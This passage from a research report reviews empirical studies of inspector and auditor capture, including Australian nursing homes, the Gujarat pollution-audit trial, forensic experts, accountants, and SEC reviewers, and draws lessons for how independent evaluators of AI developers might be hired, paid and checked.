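Braithwaite and colleagues watched skilled inspectors use this method. When a home failed the standards for food, the inspectors announced the failure while looking at the head of the kitchen, then waited in silence. The head of the kitchen accepted responsibility and promised a thorough plan to fix the problem, and the inspectors nodded respectfully.

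Social ties can therefore help an inspector who is willing to express disapproval, but not one who keeps quiet to protect a friendship. However, the study compared teams by their beliefs, which may differ from their behaviour. Nobody randomly assigned teams to homes to test the effect of those beliefs, so another difference between the teams could explain part of the result.

Praise had a similar effect. Makkai and Braithwaite's study of procedural justice rated on a scale how often inspectors praised homes, for instance by encouraging staff when they did something well. For each extra point on the scale, a home met an average of 0.62 more standards at the next inspection, after allowing for its first score and other factors. By this estimate, homes whose inspection team praised a good deal more than average (by one standard deviation) met about 1.5 more of the 31 standards than homes with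 an average team.

John Braithwaite's *Trust and Compliance* (1994) likewise found that homes improved more where trust was perceived. This could partly reflect good judgement by inspectors, who intervened more in homes that were untrustworthy and at risk of poor care. Inspectors may have trusted some homes because they could see that those homes were likely to improve.

All these studies measured improvement by inspectors' ratings. If good relations made inspectors more generous, a home's ratings could rise while its residents noticed no change. Independent inspectors agreed closely with each other, which makes a large effect of this kind unlikely but does not rule out a small one, or one that all inspectors shared.

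### Fairness and a say in the result

Managers may also be more willing to comply if they think an inspection is fair. In their study of procedural justice, Makkai and Braithwaite asked directors of nursing whether inspectors were consistent, impartial and respectful of their rights, whether homes could get mistakes corrected, and whether directors had some control over the process. They measured accuracy separately, by asking directors whether they agreed with the ratings.

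Directors who thought the process was fair were much more satisfied with the system. The combined measure of fairness, which left out accuracy, had a correlation of 0.54 with satisfaction. Satisfaction had almost no correlation with a home's first score (0.01) and only a weak one with its second (0.15). But fairness did not clearly predict whether homes improved. Each extra point on the ten-point fairness scale was associated with 0.15 more standards met, with a standard error of 0.20, so the result could easily be chance. The abstract reports 341 chief executives, but this calculation uses 192 homes because of missing answers and changes of management.

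When Makkai and Braithwaite examined each aspect of fairness separately, only control predicted improvement. Directors who felt they had some influence over the inspection were more likely to run homes whose scores rose. About 71% of directors agreed that inspectors had taken notice of what they said, and 49% thought their comments had influenced the final ratings.

The result could mean that managers try harder to meet standards when they have had a say in how inspectors apply them. It could also mean that managers who can influence the ratings talk inspectors into better ones, which would be closer to capture. Makkai and Braithwaite recognised the second possibility but thought that the close agreement between independent inspectors counted against it.

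The same problem arises when an AI developer comments on a draft report. The comments may correct mistakes and make the developer more willing to act on the findings, or they may weaken the findings. An outsider would need to compare the draft with the final version and see the evidence behind each change to tell which happened.

### Inspectors' perceived competence

Few managers in the Australian data seem to have doubted the inspectors' judgement. Directors agreed with an average of 28.5 of the 31 ratings, and 42% agreed with all of them. Agreement did not predict improvement and had little connection with satisfaction. But with so little disagreement, the study could not show what happens when managers think their inspectors are incompetent.

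Managers' beliefs about whether inspectors would catch them are more informative. In *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*, Braithwaite and Makkai found some evidence that homes complied better when their managers thought detection was likely, but no such evidence for managers' beliefs about the likelihood or severity of punishment. A manager's estimate of the chance of detection depends on how often inspectors visit as well as how skilled they seem. Still, the finding suggests that an inspector who seems likely to discover problems may have some influence without the power to impose large penalties.

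*Dialectics of Corporate Deterrence* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1994) found that the threat of sanctions improved compliance among less emotional managers but worsened it among more emotional ones. Managers' feelings of guilt predicted their homes' later compliance. Makkai and Braithwaite warn against concluding that regulation could work without sanctions or social disapproval. All the managers studied worked under a government that could cut off a home's funding, so an inspectorate without that power behind it might get different results.

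Some nursing home owners privately asked inspectors how well a manager was doing. Braithwaite and colleagues explain that inspectors were more independent than the manager's own staff and had seen many other managers at work. An owner may know little about what happens inside the home, and so has a reason to want an accurate assessment. The interests of a company's owners or directors may therefore differ from those of the managers whose work an inspector examines.

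### Later surveys in the United States

Pautz (2011), in *Reconsidering Accountability for Environmental Inspectors*, interviewed 34 inspectors in Virginia and Ohio, and the overwhelming majority thought that environmental regulation could not succeed without good relationships between inspectors and firms. The inspectors wanted to spend more time visiting firms and less time entering data. An inspector might be responsible for anywhere from 20 to several hundred sites, including businesses as different as a cigarette factory, a scrap yard and a dry cleaner. With so much to learn, she may depend on a firm's staff to explain how a site works.

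Pautz gives the example of an inspector who took over inspections of a landfill with a long record of violations. After about a year with her, the staff had become more open about their problems, and the site came into compliance. When heavy rain later caused erosion that put the site in violation, she gave the staff a week to repair the damage instead of issuing a citation. Pautz presents this as sensible professional judgement, but a captured inspector might have made the same decision. A return visit would show whether the staff had repaired the damage, and a written record would let another inspector check whether she treated unfamiliar sites the same way.

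The interviews cannot show whether closeness makes inspectors lenient, because they record only what inspectors believe about their own relationships. An inspector who had become too close to a firm might sincerely believe that the relationship helped the environment. To test this, a researcher would need to compare enforcement at different levels of relational distance, the sociological term for how little two parties have to do with each other. If closeness leads to leniency, agencies whose inspectors deal constantly with the same few firms should prosecute less often than agencies that regulate many firms they barely know. Even if the comparison showed this, agencies with long-standing relationships might prosecute less because they had solved more problems informally.

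*Managing in the Regulatory Thicket* (Amirkhanyan, Meier and O'Toole, 2017) provides evidence about both contact and perceived competence from a survey of American nursing home managers. It combined managers' opinions of how fair regulation was, how effective inspectors were and how useful the standards were inside the home. Homes whose managers had more favourable opinions later provided better care, after allowing for past performance. This relationship held for private homes, both for-profit and nonprofit, but not for government ones. Because the three opinions were combined, we can't tell from the main result how much of the relationship was due to managers' confidence in the inspectors.

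For-profit homes that had more frequent contact with regulators tended to have lower quality. Regulators may contact a home more often when its care is getting worse, so this does not show that familiarity made inspectors lenient. Amirkhanyan and colleagues controlled for earlier performance, but that would not fully account for a problem that had only recently begun. Frequent contact is also a poor measure of friendship, since regulators may contact a manager every week because they do not trust her.

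## Experiments on payment, selection and loyalty in auditing

Surveys can't easily show that a relationship makes an inspector lenient, because lenient inspectors and friendly firms may choose each other. An experimenter can avoid this problem by randomly assigning who hires an auditor or how the auditor is paid. If the audit reports then differ by more than chance would explain, the hiring or payment arrangement caused the difference.

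### The Gujarat trial

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered factories with a high potential to pollute to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory in the study normally hired and paid a private audit firm. The auditors were supposed to visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure pollutants in the factory's wastewater and chimney gases, and report to the factory and the state's pollution regulator.

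The court had included safeguards. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years and could audit at most 15 factories a year. A firm could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and it could lose its certificate for filing false reports.

Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all agreed that the audits were unreliable. Factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one at a textile factory cost roughly 40,000. Auditors and factories said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or about $200 to $300. At those prices, auditors probably often skipped some measurements. In DeAngelo's terms, they were failing to look for violations as well as to report them. The regulator distrusted the reports and gave them little more than a formal review.

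The experiment covered all 473 eligible factories in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers left 240 under the old system and chose 233 at random for a new one, which changed the auditors' position in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit, whatever the report contained.
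- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later. Auditors knew that these "backchecks" might happen.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

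Near the end of the second year, the colleges also backchecked some factories under the old system. The auditors there did not know this might happen, and the researchers did not give the results to the regulator. These backchecks allowed the first comparison between what auditors reported when factories hired them and what a second team found at the same spot.

Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine particles in boiler smoke, while the backchecks put the figure at 59%. Auditors also reported about 73% of factories as just below the limit, at between 75% and 100% of it, but the backchecks found only 19% in that range.

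Duflo and colleagues considered two other explanations for the many readings just below the limit. Factories might have been cleaning up only as much as they had to, or industry might have captured the regulator and had the limit set where factories could just meet it. In either case the backchecks would also have clustered below the limit, but they did not. The auditors were inventing numbers that would pass without attracting attention.

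Averaged over eight air and water pollutants, the gap was smaller but still large. The trial's estimates give these results for every 100 readings:

| Per 100 pollution readings | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Over the limit according to the backcheck | 44.3 | 38.5 |
| Over the limit according to the auditor | 15.5 | 33.1 |
| False passes | 28.8 | 5.4 |

Under the old system, auditors hid about two-thirds of the violations. The new system reduced false passes by 81%. For particulates, auditors under the new system still placed 39% of readings just below the limit, where the backchecks found 14%. The old-system figures may not apply to every factory in the state, because the researchers chose factories for the old-system backchecks only partly at random, giving priority to those whose auditors also worked under the new system.

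In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both the old and new systems at once. A given firm's reports were 18 percentage points less likely to show a reading within the limit at factories under the new system than at those under the old one. The same firms hid violations at some factories and reported them at others, depending on the terms on which they worked, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

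Factories also polluted less when their auditors became more truthful. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new system than at factories under the old system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings are spread). Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty factories under the old system account for part of the overall difference, and capping the highest 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations.

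The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because nearly all the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened to close a factory or cut off its electricity in more than 70% of cases with a reading over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases with a reading less than one and a half times the limit. An honest report on an AI model may likewise do little to change a developer's behaviour if nobody is likely to act on it.

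### Payment or checking

All the factories under the new system had randomly assigned auditors, central payment and backchecks together from the start, so the trial cannot fully separate the effect of who chooses and pays the auditor from the effect of checking the auditor's work.

Duflo and colleagues thought each part depended on the others. An auditor who received a higher fee but faced no checks could keep the extra money, or share it with the factory, and go on inventing numbers. Backchecks alone would do little if factories still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still bring in business. Random assignment would not help if the fee was too low to pay for any measurements.

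The researchers found some clues about the separate effects. When pay for accuracy began, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system, after falling for a year. The researchers did not randomize when that pay began, so another change at the same time could explain the jump. They also found tentative signs that audit firms became more accurate at old-system factories after a backcheck on one of their clients there. Both clues suggest that checking matters, but neither shows that it would be enough while factories still chose and paid their auditors.

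Under the original scheme, auditors hid most violations even though rotation was compulsory and they could lose their certificates. Rotation can do little if the next auditor also depends on being hired, and the threat of losing a certificate is weak if nobody repeats the measurements.

### Experts hired by opposing sides

Experiments with expert witnesses better isolate the effect of being hired. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' files, leading some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. The experts then scored each offender with two standard risk-assessment tools.

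Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores. The largest effect size (d) in the study was 0.85, meaning that the two groups' average scores differed by 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average prosecution expert in that case rated an offender as riskier than about 80% of the defence experts did.

The bias was clearer on a checklist of psychopathic traits, which a clinician has to rate, than on a more standardized tool that estimates the chance of reoffending from a fixed formula. A precise standard may limit the effect of loyalty here, as the written standards may have done in the Australian nursing homes. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that the experts did not notice their own bias even afterwards, and that the researchers sent them their scores so that they could see how they compared.

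In real cases, selection can add to this effect. Lawyers may hire experts whose views already suit the client, and experts may choose which side to work for. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, asked 206 forensic psychologists whether they would accept work in death penalty cases. Eighteen would work for the defence but not the prosecution, and none would do the reverse. On a nine-point scale of support for the death penalty, these 18 averaged 2.0, the 42 who refused all such work averaged 2.7, and the 140 who would work for either side or the court averaged 3.3.

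AI evaluation could lose its sceptics in the same way. If people who distrust AI developers refuse to work with them, the remaining evaluators will be friendlier to developers on average, even if no developer has paid or befriended them. Assigning those evaluators at random would not correct this, because the sceptics would already have left the pool. But Neal's survey concerned a much more divisive moral question, and it recorded only what psychologists said they would do.

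Later experiments have not always found that experts' conclusions depend on which side hires them. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, gave 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany a summary of a child abuse case and told each participant they were working for the defence, the accuser's side or the court. The three groups' ratings of the accuser's credibility did not differ significantly. But participants on the defence side emphasised evidence against the accuser's statement more than those on the accuser's side did.

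An AI evaluator could show loyalty in the same way, by reaching the same conclusion as a neutral colleague but filling the report with the most reassuring evidence. A reader who checked only the conclusion would miss this. Otzipka and Volbert also had half of their participants compare rival hypotheses systematically in a table, and this did not significantly change their ratings or their choice of evidence. The sample was large enough to detect medium-sized effects reliably but could easily have missed small ones.

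### Auditors under a conflict of interest

Professional accountants also judge a company's books more favorably when they imagine working for the company. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors from one of the four largest US accounting firms five cases that the accounting rules did not clearly settle. In one, a sports retailer sold memberships lasting one year, three years or a lifetime and counted all the fees as income in the year it received them. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them as its external auditor, and the other half read that they were working for an outside investor.

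Auditors working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. The auditors' own estimates of the correct figures also leaned towards the company when they were working for it, but that difference was not statistically significant. Eight extra approvals per 100 doubtful accounts is a modest effect, but a few written words were enough to produce it. There was no real client, and the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias". The participants had also recently left Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that collapsed after a criminal conviction, and several worried about how its fate reflected on them.

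Two laboratory studies then tested whether money or personal contact causes this kind of bias. In each, 112 members of the public played the roles of a company's buyer, its seller, and an adviser to each. After advising their clients, the advisers privately gave the experimenter an estimate of the company's value. They earned an extra $3 if the estimate was within $3 million of $14 million, the value set by a panel of eight professors.

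In the study of payment, sellers' advisers privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average and buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. It made no significant difference whether advisers received a fixed fee, a share of the client's gains or a chance of future business at the client's discretion. Advisers on a fixed fee were biased even though they gained nothing by favouring their clients. The advisers knew that their role had influenced them but badly underestimated how much. Buyers' advisers thought it had lowered their estimates by an average of $130,000, but their estimates were $4.2 million below the experts'.

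The hope of future business affected what advisers told their clients. Only 17% of advisers with that hope endorsed the client's own valuation without changes, compared with about half of the others, but two-thirds of the changes they suggested pushed the valuation further in the client's favour. An evaluator's readiness to criticize a client is therefore poor evidence of independence unless one also knows whether the criticism favours the client.

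In the study of personal contact, some advisers never met their clients, some sat beside them and exchanged only paperwork, and some spent a few minutes talking with them about their home towns and hobbies. Advisers again erred in their clients' favour, by $1.4 million if they had never met and by $3.5 million if they had, but the kind of contact made no statistically significant difference.

These null results provide little evidence about the effects of large fees or old friendships. The payment study had only about nine advisers for each combination of side and payment scheme, and the stakes were a few dollars. A short chat about hobbies is also a weak substitute for years of working together.

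Moore and colleagues conclude that bias under a conflict of interest is mostly unconscious, so penalties for dishonesty will do little to prevent it. But the Gujarat auditors became far more truthful when their incentives changed. The nature of the work may explain the difference. A Gujarat auditor who wrote down a false reading, or one he had never taken, could stop once honesty paid better. An adviser who has convinced himself that a generous valuation is right has no other figure that he knows to be more accurate.

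AI evaluators both report test results and interpret them. An evaluator who leaves a failed test out of a report resembles the Gujarat auditor, and a second team with the right incentives could catch the omission. Deciding that a model's worrying answer was probably a harmless quirk of the test is closer to what the adviser did, and the evaluator may sincerely believe that explanation.

### Identifying with the client

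An auditor can also become attached to a client without a long working relationship. Bauer (2015), in *The Effects of Client Identity Strength and Professional Identity Salience*, ran two experiments in which auditors had no history with the client. Auditors who identified more strongly with the client, because they shared its values, agreed more with its preferred accounting treatment. This effect disappeared when Bauer made the auditors more aware of their professional identity, which also made them more sceptical.

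Shared values of this kind are likely in AI safety. An evaluator may admire a developer's stated mission from the first day, so replacing evaluators every few years would come too late. Bauer suggests reminders of professional identity as a cheaper alternative to rotation. But accountants can be reminded of a long-established profession with its own exams and code of conduct, while AI evaluators are still working out what their profession requires.

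Bauer's doctoral dissertation, *The Effects of Situated Client Identity and Professional Identity Salience*, adds two qualifications. Auditors with a strong professional identity did not agree less with the client, even after a reminder of that identity. Identification with the client affected results on an ambiguous task, but the results on an unambiguous one were inconclusive.

Clients can also apply pressure directly. The Smith School of Business at Queen's University in Canada describes a study in which experienced auditors reviewed the accounts of a company in merger talks. In one version, managers asked the auditor to consider the corrections in light of the merger. In another, they openly asked the auditor to waive further corrections and tied the auditor's future engagement to the success of the talks.

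Newswise reports that auditors proposed smaller corrections under the open pressure, and that those who cared more about managing client relationships also proposed smaller ones. The researchers measured that attitude rather than assigning it, so it may not have caused the leniency. When auditors felt the pressure was intense enough to compromise their image of themselves as independent professionals, they pushed back and proposed larger corrections. A developer that applies mild pressure to its evaluators may therefore get more lenient evaluations than one that threatens them.

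Reporting one problem may make an auditor more lenient about the next. In an experiment in *The Unintended Consequences of Material Weakness Reporting* (Bauer, Bucaro and Estep, 2020), auditors accepted more aggressive accounting from a client after reporting a serious weakness in its financial controls. The researchers had predicted this from the psychological theory of licensing, which holds that people feel freer to relax their standards after a good deed. A critical finding in one part of an AI evaluation therefore does not guarantee that the evaluator was strict in the rest.

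### The missing experiment on AI auditors

A search found no experiments from 2025 or 2026 that varied who chose AI auditors, who paid them or how close they were to the developer. The AI auditing studies it found tested tools instead. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) compares the work of 71 people, mostly students, with and without help from AI agents, with 12 minutes for each condition. *WeAudit* (2025) followed 45 people who used an auditing system for three weeks. Proposals such as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which would stop developers from shopping for favourable auditors, must therefore rely on evidence from other industries.

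Experiments in other industries show that hiring arrangements can cause bias, and the Gujarat trial shows that a different arrangement can remove most false reports. None of them reproduces a market with very few clients. In the trial's second year, 34 audit firms served hundreds of factories, so an honest report on one factory did little harm to an auditor's prospects elsewhere. An AI evaluator assigned to a developer at random and paid from a central fund might still want to please that developer in the hope of getting its next contract, early access to its models or a job there.

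The experiments also don't test long relationships. Moore and colleagues gave advisers a few minutes with their clients, and Bauer studied auditors who had no history with theirs. An embedded evaluator may spend months inside a company, and in that time loyalty could grow or familiarity could weaken it. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments of more than a year may work better where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. Longer assignments would give the auditor more expertise, but also more time to become attached to the client.

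The Gujarat trial also depended on a legal limit on emissions and an agreed way of measuring them, and AI evaluators have no comparable common standard. Repeating a test is easier with AI in one respect, because a second team can examine exactly the same version of a model, while a factory's emissions change from day to day. If the developer allowed the second team in, such backchecks could expose a false or selective account of the results, but they would not show that the evaluator had chosen an easy test.

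There are too few leading developers to divide them into groups as the researchers divided Gujarat's factories, but an experiment could randomize the evaluators instead. Researchers could build known faults into a model, tell some evaluators that its developer had hired them and others that a regulator had, and compare which faults each group found and reported. This would measure the effect of being hired by the developer. If the evaluators also kept private records of what they found, the experiment could distinguish faults they missed from faults they chose not to report.

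## Inspection and career records on ties, training and job moves

Unlike most of the experiments, inspection records cover people who visit the same sites for years and have careers at stake. A researcher can see who made each of thousands of visits and compare what different inspectors wrote about the same restaurant, factory or ship. But nobody designed these comparisons in advance, and the records contain only what the inspectors found and chose to write down.

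### What a count of violations measures

DeAngelo's definition of audit quality also shows what a count of violations is made of. The recorded number is the actual number of violations, multiplied by the share the inspector finds and by the share of those she reports. In this invented example, the count at a factory falls from eight to six for three different reasons:

| | Actual violations | Share found | Share of those reported | Recorded violations |
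|---|---|---|---|---|
| First visit | 20 | 50% | 80% | 8 |
| Second visit, if the factory has improved | 15 | 50% | 80% | 6 |
| Second visit, if the inspector looks less carefully | 20 | 37.5% | 80% | 6 |
| Second visit, if the inspector overlooks more | 20 | 50% | 60% | 6 |

A factory that has learned to hide its faults would produce the same figures as a careless inspector, because both lower the share found.

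In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) analysed 16,795 audits of working conditions at 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all carried out by one large auditing company between 2004 and 2009. The audits checked for violations such as child labour, underpayment and blocked exits. Compared with a factory's first audit in the data, the second found 0.9 fewer violations on average, the third 2.2 fewer and the fourth 2.8 fewer. Some of this decline is probably real improvement, but the counts don't show how much. They also describe a factory in Pakistan that auditors certified in 2012 against a respected labour standard. Weeks later, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked exits and barred windows.

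The number of recorded violations can also rise because inspectors detect more of them, even when conditions have not got worse. In *Inspection Technology, Detection and Compliance*, Lee and Jin studied restaurant inspections in Florida between July 2003 and June 2009. During that time the state gave inspectors a handheld device that reminded them of about 1,000 possible violations, and the number they detected rose by 11%.

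The same doubt arises if an AI developer's evaluators report fewer concerns with each new model. To tell whether inspectors have become more lenient or sites have improved, a researcher must either hold the true condition of the site fixed or learn about it from someone other than the inspector. In the Gujarat backchecks, a second team measured the same chimney. Ordinary records seldom contain a second measurement, so researchers have had to find substitutes.

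### Inspectors who come back

One substitute is to see what happens when a new inspector takes over a site. In *A Tale of Repetition*, Jin and Lee (2018) compared what new inspectors found in Florida restaurants with what the previous inspectors had found on their second visits. New inspectors reported 13–18% more violations, even after Jin and Lee allowed for differences in how strict inspectors were.

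Improvement can't explain this result, because a restaurant that had been fixing its faults should have had fewer when the new inspector arrived. Jin and Lee think the likely reason is that inspectors pay more attention on a first visit than on later ones. An inspector who found a storeroom clean last time may not check it again. Friendship may contribute, but it isn't needed to explain the result.

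Short and colleagues found a smaller effect in factories. Teams with at least one member who had audited the factory before recorded 4% fewer violations than teams of newcomers. The researchers compared audits of the same factory and controlled for how many it had already had, so that they would not mistake the general decline in violations from one audit to the next for leniency. The auditing company said it assigned people by language, availability and the need for a qualified team leader. If so, it was not deliberately sending friendly auditors to particular factories.

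About two-thirds of the audits had at least two auditors, so a returning auditor often worked with a colleague who might be seeing the factory for the first time. This may be one reason the effect was smaller than in Florida.

Short and colleagues suggest several explanations for the lower counts. Returning auditors may concentrate on the problems they found last time, or come to see matters as the managers do. In the worst case, familiarity makes it easier to offer them a bribe. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, which call for different remedies. For example, a checklist may help an auditor who overlooks problems but will not prevent bribery.

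Familiarity was a fairly minor influence in these audits. The average audit recorded 6.5 violations, and the study estimated how that number changed with the team and the payment:

| Difference between audits | Change in recorded violations |
|---|---|
| A team member has audited the factory before | −0.3 |
| The factory or its agent pays, instead of the buyer | −0.6 |
| All-female team instead of all-male | +0.35 |
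| Mixed team instead of all-male | nearly +0.5 |
| One more training course for the team's best-trained member | +0.14 |

Payment by the factory had twice the effect of a returning auditor but far less effect than the whole package of reforms in Gujarat, where factories had both chosen and paid their auditors. In this study, the buyer nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay. The comparison suggests that clients have much more power over an auditor when they can choose the auditor than when they only pay, although the two studies differ in many other ways.

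Short and colleagues recommend that companies regularly rotate the individuals who audit a supplier. However, several managers of auditing firms told them that people who already know a factory and its staff can finish an audit faster. Rotation could slow AI evaluations much more, because an evaluator may need weeks to understand a developer's systems. Adding a newcomer to an experienced team might preserve some of the knowledge and still provide a new perspective.

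### Shared nationality

Inspectors may favour people they have never met but regard as their own kind, or ingroup. Park, Lee and Hahl (2025), in *Mitigating ingroup bias in regulatory firms*, studied 86 inspectors at a private company that inspects ships and cargo in port, covering 24,650 inspections of 462 vessels. Every inspector was a national of the country where the company worked, so Park and colleagues treated domestic clients as the inspectors' ingroup and foreign clients as the outgroup. They used the length of an inspection to measure its rigour.

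Carnegie Mellon University's *Why Do Regulatory Firms Sometimes Underperform?* reports that inspectors were, on average, less rigorous with domestic clients than with foreign ones. This reversed after a large accident at sea, when they became stricter with domestic clients.

The reversal is strong evidence that misplaced trust caused the leniency, because the accident gave inspectors a reason to stop trusting ships merely because they were domestic. A shared language and familiar paperwork can make inspections of domestic ships shorter, but the accident did not remove those advantages. The evidence is not conclusive, since new rules for domestic ships after the accident could also have produced the reversal.

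The bias came from inspectors who identified less with their profession and its standards. They were more lenient towards domestic clients before the accident and accounted for the correction afterwards. Inspectors with a strong sense of professionalism treated domestic and foreign clients alike. This fits Bauer's experiments, in which reminding auditors of their professional identity stopped them from siding with clients whose values they shared. *Ingroup Bias in Regulatory Enforcement and Implications for Food Integrity* (Anwari and Souza Monteiro, 2026), a trial registered in August, will test whether a reminder to be impartial has a similar effect on people playing the role of food inspectors.

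Inspection time is a limited measure because a longer inspection doesn't necessarily find more of what matters. Familiarity may also explain part of the difference. The average vessel in the data went through about 53 inspections, and if domestic ships came into port more often, their crews would have known the inspectors better. The researchers also studied only one company in one region.

### Shared schools

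An auditor who went to the same university as a client's executives could learn more from them or treat them more leniently. Guan, Su and colleagues (2016), in *Do school ties between auditors and client executives influence audit outcomes?*, compared auditors in China with and without such ties. Those with ties were more likely to give a favourable opinion, especially when the company was in financial distress.

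The connected auditors' clients were also more likely to correct their earnings downwards later, which suggests that the auditors gave favourable opinions because they accepted figures they should have challenged, rather than because they understood the companies better. Share prices responded less to these companies' reported earnings, which suggests that investors gave those earnings less weight. Connected auditors also earned higher fees, which CUHK Business School's *Guanxi and Auditing* interprets as a probable favour in return.

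The business school, where one of the researchers works, adds that the effect was weaker with large audit firms and where the auditor and client were far apart. Large firms have more reputation to lose, and people who work in different cities may form weaker bonds. Auditors with social ties to members of the client's audit committee, the part of the board that deals with the auditor, also made fewer and milder criticisms. Wang, Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Do alumni relationships between executive directors and auditors matter for financial reporting quality?*, studied Chinese listed companies from 2009 to 2019 and likewise found more earnings manipulation where auditors and directors had attended the same university.

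The later corrections help rule out the possibility that connected auditors had better clients. They don't prove that the school tie made the auditors lenient, because companies choose their auditors. Executives who plan to inflate earnings may look for an old classmate to audit them, but a stranger chosen for the same purpose might have been just as lenient.

### Former employers

A company can't choose who reviews its accounts at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the agency that oversees American listed companies. Many of the agency's accountants used to work for the Big Four accounting firms, which audit most of those companies. A former Deloitte accountant may therefore review a company that Deloitte audits.

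Kubic, Toynbee and Silva (2024), in *Conflicted Regulators*, used freedom of information requests to trace the careers of more than 250 of these accountants and then examined over 19,000 reviews. Their main test used only accounts that companies later had to correct, so if a team raised no objection, it was not because the accounts were sound.

Teams with no tie to the company's auditor caught the error 32% of the time, compared with 16–19% for teams with a tie, according to the McCombs School of Business' *Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight*. The catch rate was therefore about 40–50% lower for teams with a tie. Kubic and colleagues had put the reduction at about 30% in the 2024 summary of their working paper.

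The connected teams were less likely to ask about the parts of the accounts that later proved wrong. When they did ask, their comments were less likely to make the company correct its accounts.

A difference in skill probably does not explain the result. About 76% of the accountants who did the reviews had a tie to a Big Four firm, so the comparison is often between a former Deloitte accountant reviewing a Deloitte client and a former KPMG accountant reviewing a similar company. The two would have similar training and experience, but only the first would be checking accounts that a former employer had approved. By the same reasoning, a former employee of one AI developer might be a useful evaluator of another developer's models.

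Toynbee, in *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?*, stresses that the accountants who moved to the SEC had no financial stake in the outcome and no continuing relationship with their former firm. She suspects that the bias is unconscious. It is strongest in the first three to five years at the SEC and fades with time, but the agency seems to guard against it only in the first year. Accountants had a 3% chance of being assigned a company that their former employer had audited in their first year, and a 25% chance by the second. The bias was also weaker among people who had held another job between the accounting firm and the SEC.

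The test uses only errors that came to light, and ties might matter more or less for errors that nobody noticed. Researchers could run a similar test for AI. When a serious fault emerges after a model's release, they could check which evaluators had tested for it, what those evaluators reported and where they had worked before.

### Training and experience

Inspectors also differ in how much they know. *Exploring the Information Asymmetry Gap*, by Macher, Mayo and Nickerson, covers more than 14,000 inspections of about 3,700 drug factories by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) over 14 years. More than 700 investigators carried out the inspections. The law required an inspection at least every two years. The FDA gave manufacturers only broad guidelines and left its investigators wide latitude in applying them.

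Macher and colleagues found large differences between investigators, even after controlling for differences between factories, industries and technologies. Some were 30% more likely than the median investigator to impose a sanction, and others were 20% less likely. If, hypothetically, the median investigator sanctioned 40% of factories, the same factory would face a 52% chance of a sanction with one investigator and 32% with another. The differences remained substantial after the researchers accounted for the possibility that the FDA sent certain investigators to certain kinds of factory.

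Part of the variation depended on the amount and type of FDA training investigators had received and on how often they took part in inspections. Macher and colleagues conclude that an agency can reduce the advantage firms gain from knowing more about their own operations. They also suggest that choosing investigators at random might prevent a firm from capturing the individuals who inspect it. But when investigators vary this much, random assignment makes a firm's treatment depend partly on luck, and a firm with a harsh result can fairly complain that another investigator would have passed it.

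A difference in sanctions does not show which investigator was right. Training might lead someone to impose more sanctions because she sees more faults, or fewer because she knows which faults are harmless. Short and colleagues cite an older account of government inspection by Eugene Bardach and Robert Kagan, who thought that new inspectors report every fault because they lack the confidence to judge how serious each one is, while experienced inspectors let minor faults pass. An experienced inspector may therefore list fewer violations because she has better judgement, but in the record this looks the same as leniency.

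In the factory audits, experience generally led to more recorded violations, but each additional year added less. Specific training also increased the number recorded, while a graduate degree made no significant difference. The auditing company ran courses on skills such as interpreting labour laws and detecting falsified payrolls. A team whose best-trained member had taken nine courses recorded about one more violation than a team whose best-trained member had taken two. That is around three times the effect of a returning auditor, so a well-trained auditor who knew the factory might still report more than a poorly trained newcomer.

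This comparison holds the factory constant, so worse factories are unlikely to explain why well-trained auditors found more violations. Some of the extra violations may not have been genuine, but most items on the list, such as whether an exit was blocked, were hard to make up.

In a second article, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) looked at how working conditions changed over time. Suppliers improved more when their auditors were highly trained and when the monitoring programme signalled a cooperative approach, and especially when both were true. Highly trained auditors tend to find more violations at any given visit, so when their counts fall quickly from one visit to the next, real improvement is a more likely explanation than lax auditing. Signs of cooperation alone are harder to interpret, since a friendly auditor might also become less strict.

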